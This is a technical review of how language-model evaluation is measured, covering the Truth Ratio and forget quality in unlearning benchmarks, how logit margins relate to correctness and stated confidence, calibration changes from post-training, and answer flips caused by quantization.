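### The Truth Ratio

Lettered options can't show what a model has retained from particular sentences. Researchers face this problem in unlearning, where they alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is an unlearning benchmark built from 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. A model is trained on all 200, and an unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The result is compared with a *retain model*, which has trained only on the other authors.

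Their main measure, the Truth Ratio, compares a true answer with several false ones. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in.

- The original answer, which the model saw in training, is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."
- The paraphrased answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction."
- A perturbed answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance."

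GPT-4 writes the paraphrase and five perturbed answers, which keep the paraphrase's template but change the facts. The ratio uses the paraphrase because training may have inflated the probability of the original's exact wording. For each answer, Maini and colleagues take the probability of the whole string and raise it to the power of 1 divided by the number of tokens. This is the same as taking the exponential of the mean log-probability per token. Then

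Truth Ratio = (average normalised probability of the perturbed answers) / (normalised probability of the paraphrased answer)

Suppose the paraphrase has a mean log-probability of −0.5, so its normalised probability is exp(−0.5) = 0.607, and three perturbed answers have normalised probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The perturbed answers average 0.30, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.607 = 0.49. A ratio below 1 means that the model gives the true answer a higher normalised probability than it gives the false answers on average.

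Later papers have changed the formula. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) keep the average in the numerator. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean instead, the cube root of 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.10, which is 0.247. This lowers the ratio to 0.41. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) divides the correct answer's probability by the sum of the correct and incorrect answers' probabilities, so a higher value now means that the correct answer is more probable relative to the incorrect one. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for such tests, also describes a variant that takes the smaller of the ratio and its inverse. This variant shows how far apart the two probabilities are, but not which answer is more probable.

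| Version | Value in the example | Value if all answers score the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the wrong answers / correct | 0.49 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of the wrong answers / correct | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1 minus the first version, or 0 if that is negative (TOFU's version for knowledge the model should keep) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Correct / (correct + wrong), with wrong at 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of the ratio and its inverse, with wrong at 0.30 | 0.49 | 1 |

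The negative logarithm of the geometric version is exactly the average per-token margin between the correct answer and each wrong one, here −log 0.41, or about 0.90. The gold margin is much smaller, log(0.607 / 0.50) = 0.19, because it compares the correct answer with only the highest-scoring wrong one.

Because of this averaging, neither version shows whether the model ranks the correct answer first. If the wrong answers score 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, the first version is still 0.49, although one wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one. The geometric version improves, from 0.41 to 0.32.

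Length normalisation also pushes the ratio towards 1 for long answers. If a false answer has the same number of tokens as the true one and a hundredth of its total probability, the ratio is 0.63 when both have 10 tokens and 0.89 when both have 40, because the words that the two answers share dilute the difference. A ratio of 0.89 may therefore reflect a strong preference about one word in a long sentence.

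### Comparing two models' ratios

A single Truth Ratio doesn't show whether a model has forgotten something. A model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro may still give "Historical Fiction" a higher probability than "Romance", because of her name or because the phrase is common. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for every question about the forgotten authors with both the unlearned model and the retain model, and compare the two sets of values.

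They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each model's ratios that are at most r and finds the r where the two shares differ most. If 70% of one model's ratios are at most 0.6 and 40% of the other's are, the gap there is 0.30. The p-value is the probability that the largest gap would be at least as big as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value *forget quality*. A high value is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retain model. Zhang and colleagues count forgetting as successful when forget quality is above 0.05.

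The test can detect training on the forgotten authors. When Maini and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B models trained with and without those authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods they tried raised the p-value above 0.05 when removing just two authors.

A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one, especially for a small test. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with the 40 questions from two authors, which passes easily, but less than one in a million with the 400 questions from 20 authors. Forget quality therefore can't be compared directly between the benchmark's difficulty levels. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question. If the unlearned model remembered one author and had been pushed too far on another, the two errors could partly cancel out.

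### The choice of reference wording

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that forget quality depends too much on which sentences researchers score. They trained LLaMA3.1-8B on TOFU and removed two authors with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the answers to be forgotten. They then computed forget quality with TOFU's paraphrases and again with the original answers. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score.

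Forget quality was −5.03 with the paraphrases, up from −20.73 before unlearning, but −31.05 with the original answers. The model had kept at least some of the material. When asked about the parents of one supposedly forgotten author, it still answered word for word that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

TOFU scores a paraphrase of the training sentence because scoring the exact sentence could exaggerate how well a model knows a fact. But an unusually high probability for the exact sentence is also the clearest trace of memorisation, and a score based on the paraphrase can miss it.

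TOFU's metric overstated the improvement in this example, but the model that remembered the answers still clearly failed the test. The threshold p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a score of −1.3, and the model scored −5.03. Two sets of 40 ratios can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²²·⁷, so the score of −31.05 must come from pooled data or a different logarithm. This makes the size of the change less reliable than its direction.

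A second result from Cho and colleagues is stronger evidence against the metric. When they used a method called Inverted Hinge Loss to make a model forget 20 authors, it came close to the best possible forget quality. But when asked for the profession of one author's father, the model only repeated the word "the". Retain models guess plausible jobs, such as videographer or dermatologist. The Truth Ratio can't detect this difference because it scores only sentences that the model didn't write.

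Their proposed fix, FADE, generates 100 answers per question from both the retain model and the unlearned model. For each of the retain model's answers, it subtracts the log-probability under the unlearned model from that under the retain model, then averages the differences. It does the same for the unlearned model's answers with the two models swapped, and adds the two averages. The sum is near 0 if the models behave alike. Two retain models also differ slightly by chance, so Cho and colleagues use the score between such models as a realistic target. None of the five unlearning methods they tested came close to it, and two, including gradient ascent, moved further away as unlearning continued.

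FADE does not depend on a choice of reference wording, but a high score does not show whether a privacy problem remains. A model is far from the retain model if it still recites the facts it was meant to forget, but also if it has lost them and writes gibberish. FADE also needs a retain model, as forget quality does, and outside a benchmark there usually isn't one.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Truth Ratio as a significant advance that can detect both too little and too much unlearning across a whole set of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* still used it in 2026. The second paper pairs it with extraction strength, which measures how much of the original answer the model reproduces when it writes freely. Extraction strength would have caught the florist and game developer examples, whichever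 paraphrase the Truth Ratio used.

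## Does a larger margin mean that the answer is more likely to be right?

A larger margin usually means that the answer is more likely to be right, but the strength of the link varies a great deal. The same model's margin can separate right answers from wrong ones very well when it judges which of two image patches has the higher contrast, but only a little better than chance when it judges which of two cities has more people. Part of the link comes from question difficulty, because models tend to have large margins on easy questions and get most of them right.

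The most detailed test is the 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, discussed in the first section. They tested whether the margin behaves like a signal that an ideal decision-maker could use to work out its own chance of being right.

### A noisy observer

The test comes from a theory in neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Imagine an observer who has to say which of two patches, left or right, has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true difference, positive when the right patch has more contrast. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it,

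d = Δ + ε

where ε is random error. The observer answers "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given d, and it increases with the distance of d from zero.

Nobody can observe d inside a language model. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested whether the logit margin between the two answers rises and falls as d would. If it does, four patterns should appear:

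1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The logit of "right" minus the logit of "left" increases steadily with Δ.
3. Among equally difficult items, answers with larger margins are more often correct.
4. As items get easier, the margin grows on correct answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

The fourth pattern may seem odd, since one might expect an easy item to produce a large margin whatever the answer. But on an easy item, Δ is far from zero, and only an unusually large error can push d to the wrong side. Even larger errors are much rarer, so d usually ends up only just past zero. On a hard item, a moderate error can carry d well past it. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

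| True difference Δ | Correct answers | Average distance of d from zero when correct | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The third pattern follows from the same assumptions. For an item with a true difference of Δ, compare the chance that d lands at a distance m on the correct side with the chance that it lands equally far out on the wrong side. The odds of being correct are

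exp(−(m − Δ)²/2) / exp(−(m + Δ)²/2) = exp(2Δm)

With Δ = 1, answers at a distance of 0.5 are correct 73% of the time and answers at a distance of 2 are correct 98% of the time, although the items are equally difficult.

These patterns help rule out the possibility that the margin measures only how easy an item looks. Such a margin would still predict correctness, because the model answers easy items correctly more often, but it would be just as large on the easy items the model got wrong as on those it got right.

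A human observer's noise varies from one viewing to the next, but a language model computes the same logits every time it gets the same image. Kumaran and colleagues therefore created variation by making many images of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant ways, such as the random texture of the patches or the exact position of a shape.

### Patches, circles, shapes and cities

Besides the contrast task, they used two other visual tasks. In one, the model had to say which of two circles was larger, and in the other, whether a rounded square was more angular or more round. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B. They also ran the contrast task on Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, and read its margin shortly before it finished reasoning.

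The table shows how well the strength of the evidence in the image (such as the difference in contrast) and the margin each predict whether an answer is correct.

| Model and task | AUROC, strength of evidence | AUROC, margin | AUROC, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3 12B, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
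| Gemma 3 12B, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

Gemma 4's shape judgements are the exception, since the strength of the evidence predicted correctness better than the margin did. But the two together predicted it better than either alone, so the margin contains information about the particular image beyond its nominal difficulty. When Kumaran and colleagues compared only images with evidence of similar strength, answers with larger margins were still correct more often.

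The fourth pattern appeared in every visual comparison they analysed except one. On Qwen's contrast task, for example, the margin rose with the contrast difference when the answer was correct (a slope of 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (−1.11). The exception was Gemma 3 on the same task, where the margins of wrong answers stayed flat. They left out Gemma 4's size judgements because its accuracy was 50.9% and a strong bias towards one answer dominated its choices.

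The shape task is weaker evidence than the other two because there is no fact about when a rounded square becomes "round". Kumaran and colleagues instead used each model's own average boundary, which was 73% of the way from a square to a circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. An answer counted as "correct" if it agreed with the model's usual choice, so the margin in this task predicts consistency rather than truth.

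A bias towards one answer also makes a margin harder to interpret. When the two circles were equally large, Qwen said the lower one was larger only about 12.5% of the time. Such a bias shifts every margin in the same direction. A margin of 2 in favour of "below" is then better evidence than a margin of 2 in favour of "above", because the first arose despite the bias.

Kumaran and colleagues tested memory instead of vision by asking models which of two cities had the larger population. They report drawing 5,000 cities with more than a million people from a public database. The world has only several hundred cities that large, so the set probably included smaller and less familiar ones, which may partly explain why Qwen was right on only 61.8% of the 50,000 pairs. Among pairs with similar population ratios, answers with larger margins were still more likely to be right (odds ratio 1.36). The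 fourth pattern also appeared in both Qwen and Gemma 3.

The margin's AUROC on the city task was only 0.590 for Qwen and 0.592 for Gemma 3, where guessing would give 0.5. With 50,000 pairs, even a weak relationship is easy to detect, so the margin can have all the properties the theory predicts and still be of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

### When the model may withhold its answer

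Kumaran and colleagues also gave Qwen the option to abstain on the contrast task. After each judgement, they showed the model its own answer and told it to abstain if it estimated that the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy was 92.2% for all answers and 99.95% for those where the model did not abstain.

The model abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, it kept 123, almost all of them correct, and withheld about 800 correct answers along with 77 wrong ones. Its instructions were to withhold answers with less than a 60% chance of being correct, but the withheld answers were correct far more often than that, so the model was not applying the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues had chosen 60% because more permissive prompts made the model keep nearly every answer and stricter ones made it keep almost none.

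The experiment does support a link between the margin and the model's later behaviour. The margin predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the evidence, and using both raised it only to 0.843. The model's decisions matched a rule that abstains on the smallest margins in 91.6% of trials. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two unrelated rules that each abstained in 87.7% of trials would agree on about 78% of them.

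### What happened with complex images

For a harder test, Kumaran and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. They asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 whether two groups had the same number of objects, or whether a certain object was present, and blurred the images to make the questions harder.

The margin helped to predict correctness even when the amount of blur was already known. Adding it as a second predictor raised AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072, for example from 0.666 to 0.726 for Qwen's counting. It also helped after controlling for other sources of difficulty, such as the number of colours and how crowded the scene was, wherever the effect could be estimated reliably.

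But as the images became clearer, the margins of wrong answers stayed about the same in three of the four comparisons and grew slightly in Qwen's counting. So a wrong answer about a clear image could have as large a margin as one about a blurred image.

Kumaran and colleagues do not treat this as evidence against the theory. A difference in contrast favours one answer over the other, but blur only removes information. Because nobody knows how blur affects the evidence the model uses to count objects, the theory makes no firm prediction about the margins of wrong answers. The model may be using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information or combining good information badly.

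They illustrate the first possibility with a memory test in which a model must choose which of two items appeared more often during an experiment. If the model cannot separate how often the items appeared from how familiar they were beforehand, its margin will reflect both. The margin might then be a sensible measure of total familiarity and still look wrong when researchers compare it with the experiment's record.

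This caution is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on complex tasks. If shrinking margins count as support and a lack of shrinkage doesn't count at all, no result from CLEVR could count against the theory. For a fair test, someone would have to specify in advance what evidence the model should use. Until then, there is no good reason to expect wrong answers to easy but complex questions to have small margins.

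### From ranking to probability

Even a margin that ranks answers well may not give the right probabilities. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 for the model Microsoft-Decision-1, based on the probability of its chosen answer. Its expected calibration error was 0.331, so its probabilities were off by about 33 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

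A fitted temperature can often correct poor calibration. Kumaran and colleagues chose a temperature for each visual task using one set of trials and checked it on 2,000 others. Qwen's margins then gave well-calibrated probabilities on all three tasks.

The city task shows how large the correction can be. If the softmax probabilities of two answers were calibrated, each extra logit of margin would multiply the odds of being correct by exp(1), or about 2.7. The measured odds ratio of 1.36 appears to be per logit, since Kumaran and colleagues describe the predictor as the raw margin. A temperature of about 3.3 would bring the two into line, because exp(1/3.3) is about 1.36. For Gemma 3, the odds ratio was only 1.13, which corresponds to a temperature of about 8. A margin of 3 would then mean roughly 71% confidence for Qwen and 59% for Gemma 3, where the uncorrected softmax gives 95% for both.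 (These are rough figures, because the odds ratios come from comparisons between pairs with similar population ratios.)

One temperature may also fail when some evidence is less reliable than the rest. Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on both a sharp image and a noisy one. If the margin reflects the noise, the two answers are equally likely to be correct. If it measures only the strength of the evidence, the answer about the noisy image is less likely to be correct, and the same temperature can't be right for both. Kumaran and colleagues could not tell which is true, because strength and reliability changed together in their tasks. To find out, researchers would have to vary them separately.

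Changing the temperature cannot help if the margin ranks answers badly. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured the top-two margins of a Qwen model and of Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. The margin's AUROC was 0.734 in English and 0.646 in Arabic for Qwen, and 0.600 in English and 0.579 in Arabic for Jais. The English and Arabic questions were different, so language may not explain the gaps between their scores. When Jais answered only the 20% of questions with the largest margins, it was wrong 44.8% of the time in English and 54.3% in Arabic. The probability of the top answer did slightly better than the margin, raising AUROC by at most 0.016.

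### Does confidence depend on the question or the answer?

AUROC can make a score look better at judging answers than it is, because it usually compares answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning attempts, some at the same question and some at different ones. A score based on the gap between logits ranked the correct attempt higher 80.1% of the time when the questions differed, but only 58.3% when they were the same. About 99% of the pairs involved different questions, so the overall AUROC of 0.799 almost completely hides the weaker result.

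Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show with a simulation how misleading this can be. Suppose each question has its own chance c of getting a correct answer, and that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Now give every answer to a question the score c without looking at the answer. The score is perfectly calibrated in theory, and its measured calibration error was 0.01. Its AUROC was 0.83, which agrees with a direct calculation. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, so their scores have density 2c, and those of wrong answers have density 2(1 − c). The chance that a random correct answer has the higher score is

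∫ 2c(2c − c²) dc from 0 to 1 = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

But this score gives correct and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A good AUROC across questions is therefore not evidence that a score would do well on an answer contrast set, where the question stays the same.

Xia and colleagues propose three further tests for measures of confidence. *Robustness* means that rewording the instructions doesn't change the confidence in an answer. *Stability* means that answers with the same meaning get the same confidence, and *sensitivity* means that answers with different meanings get different confidence. They applied the tests to ten ways of measuring confidence, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. For stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question and had OpenAI's GPT-4o group those with the same meaning.

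To calculate sensitivity, they compare the largest group of answers with the smallest. If confidence differs by 0.20 on average between the two groups and by 0.02 within the largest group, sensitivity is 0.18. Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores. These are the results for three of the ten methods, averaged over the models:

| Method | Questions | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
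|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | SciQ (science) | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same, after rescaling | SciQ (science) | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Confidence stated in words | SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | PopQA (general facts) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same, after rescaling | PopQA (general facts) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
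| Confidence stated in words | PopQA (general facts) | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Most of the ten methods were robust and stable but had little sensitivity. Xia and colleagues conclude that these methods barely distinguish between answers with different meanings, possibly because they use the answer itself too little. One method, which estimates confidence from the question before the model has answered, had a sensitivity of 0.00 on both sets. Token probabilities did better than most.

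The sensitivity figures can be misleading, however. Rescaling compresses the scores without changing their order, so in the table sensitivity falls from 0.17 to 0.04 while AUROC stays the same. A low figure may therefore mean only that a method gives scores in a narrow range. The measure also ignores direction, so a method that gave more confidence to the worse answer would count as sensitive. Finally, a good confidence score might reasonably be low for two answers with different meanings if both are wrong, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" for the capital of Australia.

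Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that altering an image could raise or lower a model's confidence without changing its written answer.

### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so users often ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this reported confidence with confidence computed from the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice questions. For four models that answered without reasoning first, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for computed confidence, from 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose a verbal label, and from 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number.

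The models then had to decide whether to give each answer to a user or reply with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for verbal labels and 0.20 for numbers, compared with 0.018 for the computed confidence.

This comparison could be misleading, because if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, stated confidence will predict abstention very well even if it reflects only the chance of being correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the computed confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer.

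This finding is compatible with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which found that stated confidence contains information that token probabilities do not. The additional information need not be about correctness. The paper also found signs that the model forms its confidence just after finishing the answer, before it has to report anything. When the researchers copied the model's internal activity at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell.

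Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models a question with an answer and had each model state the probability that the answer was correct. They then varied the answer while keeping the question the same. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model's mistakes on the same question. In 46% of pairs, both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. The models did give low confidence to obviously unsuitable answers, such as the answer to a different question, which got 18.3% on average.

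The wording of a correct answer affected how confident models were in it. Kim and Kang used trivia questions with several accepted answers and compared models' confidence in the dataset's main form of the answer with their confidence in the first listed alternative. Models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence, although both were correct. They also gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than they gave another model's wrong answers.

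When the models rated their own answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, even though it can hardly separate right from wrong answers to the same question. That figure compares answers to different questions, so a model can get a respectable AUROC by stating high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, much like the simulated score that ignores the answer.

Kim and Kang also found that the comparison between stated and computed confidence depends heavily on the prompt. They calculated the average probability per token of the same answer after different prompts. When the prompt was only the question, this score had an AUROC of 0.568, worse than stated confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, the AUROC was 0.757, better than stated confidence, and the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Most of this reversal came from the instructions,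 particularly from asking for a short answer. A plausible reason is that chat models often reply to a bare question in full sentences, which makes a short answer improbable even when it is correct.

A margin between two short answers might be less affected by this problem, because any penalty they share cancels out. Kim and Kang did not test margins, but they tried a multiple-choice format in which the model answers with a letter. In that format, the prompt changed the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method did better.

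Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence does not necessarily make that confidence depend on its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and measured how its stated confidence in its reading of the image changed. The distribution of stated confidence barely changed in 64 to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, this rose to 70 to 79%, so the stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

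### How post-training changes calibration

A model first learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer or solve problems. Both *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarise earlier research in which post-training made calibration worse.

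*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports results on 22,267 factual questions. Before post-training, the models usually gave low probabilities to their wrong answers, and each made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. After post-training, many wrong answers had probabilities of 0.95 or more. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

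A simple calculation suggests why some kinds of post-training have this effect. Suppose that answer A is correct in 70% of similar cases and answer B in the other 30%, and that the model gives A a probability of q. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when it produces the correct answer. Its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q is 1. The training therefore keeps pushing the margin up, although A is wrong in 30% of cases. Supervised training instead raises the log-probability of the correct answers it is shown, and the average

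0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

is highest when q is 0.7. The best margin is then log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Real training is more complicated, and developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model, but the incentives differ in this way.

The experimental results are broadly consistent. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased models' confidence and overconfidence. But calibration errors on mathematics were already above 0.3 before this training, so the good calibration that *The Alignment Paradox* found on factual questions does not extend to every task.

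*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three kinds of further training on Qwen3-4B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training restored good calibration, but neither more reinforcement learning nor direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did so. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy rose. If a model is always 95% confident and its accuracy improves from 70% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

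Benchmark scoring may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks have no reason to preserve small margins on questions their models cannot answer.

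The models named in these post-training results have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models of 2026. The results do show that post-training can change how likely an answer with a given margin is to be right, even within a single model family. A temperature fitted before post-training may be badly wrong afterwards.

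## Do small margins predict which answers change when a model is compressed?

Small margins are good predictors of which answers change, as long as compression alters the model's logits only slightly. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, most often by quantization, which rounds the model's numbers so they can be stored with fewer bits. The rounding shifts every logit a little, and answers with small margins are the most likely to change. If compression damages the model badly, answers with large margins change too, and margins predict the changes much less well.

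### The exact condition for a flip

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state exactly when the first choice changes. Let z(a) be the original logit of the leading answer and z(v) that of a rival. Let Δ(a) and Δ(v) be the amounts by which compression changes them. The first choice changes if and only if at least one rival v satisfies

Δ(v) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(v)

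The left side is how much the rival gains on the leader, and the right side is the original gap between them. The condition rearranges z(v) + Δ(v) > z(a) + Δ(a). It assumes that no two answers tie for first place, because software breaks exact ties by a fixed rule.

To take first place, the runner-up must gain more than the top-two margin on the top answer, and any other answer must gain even more. With logits of 5.0, 3.8, 2.0 and 1.0, the third answer would have to gain more than 3.0 on the top answer. If it did, it could take first place even if the runner-up gained nothing.

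If the top two logits differ by 1.2 and compression moves every logit by less than half that margin, or 0.6, the model's answer will not change. Du and colleagues consider this guarantee too cautious when applied to a whole vocabulary, because the tokens whose logits move most are rarely among the top two.

### Treating the change as random noise

The exact condition requires the compressed model's logits, so it can't predict flips in advance. For that, we need an assumption about how compression changes the scores. The simplest one is that it adds random noise to the margin between two answers. If the original margin is m, the new one is m + e, where e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The answer flips when e is below −m, so

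P(flip) = P(e < −m) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With s = 0.5, the results are:

| Original margin | Margin divided by s | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.003% |

The total number of flips depends on how many answers were close to begin with. Suppose margins are evenly spread near zero, with a share f of all answers in each unit of margin. The expected share of answers that flip is then

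f × ∫ Φ(−m/s) dm from 0 to ∞ = f × s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × f × s

If the share of close calls, f, is 10% and the noise, s, is 0.5, about 2% of answers flip. Halving either f or s halves the number of flips. Under the same assumptions, about 98% of the flips come from answers with margins below 2s.

### Accuracy hides most flips

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure of compression in 2024. They gave the original 16-bit model and its compressed versions the same questions, and counted the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are their results for Llama2-70B-chat after a 4-bit method from the software library bitsandbytes:

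| Task | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings to passages) | 82.2% | −0.8 | 2.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.9% | −0.6 | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 75.4% | −1.3 | 4.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.8% | −0.5 | 4.9% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 54.3% | −0.9 | 5.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 76.2% | −1.1 | 5.2% |
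| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.2% | −0.8 | 5.7% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.9% | 0.0 | 5.8% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 43.3% | +0.9 | 18.3% |

On Winogrande, accuracy did not change, although almost 6% of the answers flipped. Smaller models' answers usually flipped more often. With the same method, 10.7% of the 7-billion-parameter version's MMLU answers flipped. Gentler compression caused far fewer flips. Rounding only the weights, to 8 bits, flipped 0.3% of the larger model's MMLU answers.

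The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer on MMLU can change to any of three other options, only one of which is right. This happened in the 70-billion-parameter model because compression changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance. As a result, about 3.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right.

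Wrong answers changed more often because the model had smaller margins on them. The average margin between its top two probabilities was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

The same cancellation occurs in reward models, which give each answer a single score for its quality. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose between their outputs. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) rounded eight reward models to 4 bits and checked which of two answers each model scored higher. In one model with a billion parameters, 4.0% of 2,985 decisions changed. Sixty of these became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

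In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted image classifiers and one text classifier into the formats that phones and servers use. One 8-bit conversion of the image classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.1% of the model's 7,854 decisions. It introduced 114 errors and corrected 102, so accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points.

Some flips are harmless. Shewale and colleagues had the billion-parameter reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. Rounding changed the chosen solution in 50.3% of problems but the final answer in only 4.5%. With so many candidates, several often had nearly the same score, and most swaps were between solutions that reached the same answer.

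### Most flips happen at small margins

Dutta and colleagues showed for one model that answers with a small margin between the top two probabilities changed more often. Three studies from 2026 measured how well the margin identifies the answers that change.

For the reward models, Shewale and colleagues estimated s directly, as the standard deviation of the change in margin between the original and the rounded model. Their margins are differences between reward scores rather than token logits, but the noise model applies in the same way. In each of the 30 combinations of model and rounding method they tested, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips came from comparisons with an original margin below 2s. This is close to the 98% that the noise model gives for evenly spread margins.

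For the largest reward model and one of the rounding methods, every flip occurred among the 7% of comparisons with margins below 2s. For the smallest model, 25% of comparisons had margins that small. This helps explain why small models flip more often, since more of their decisions are close relative to the noise.

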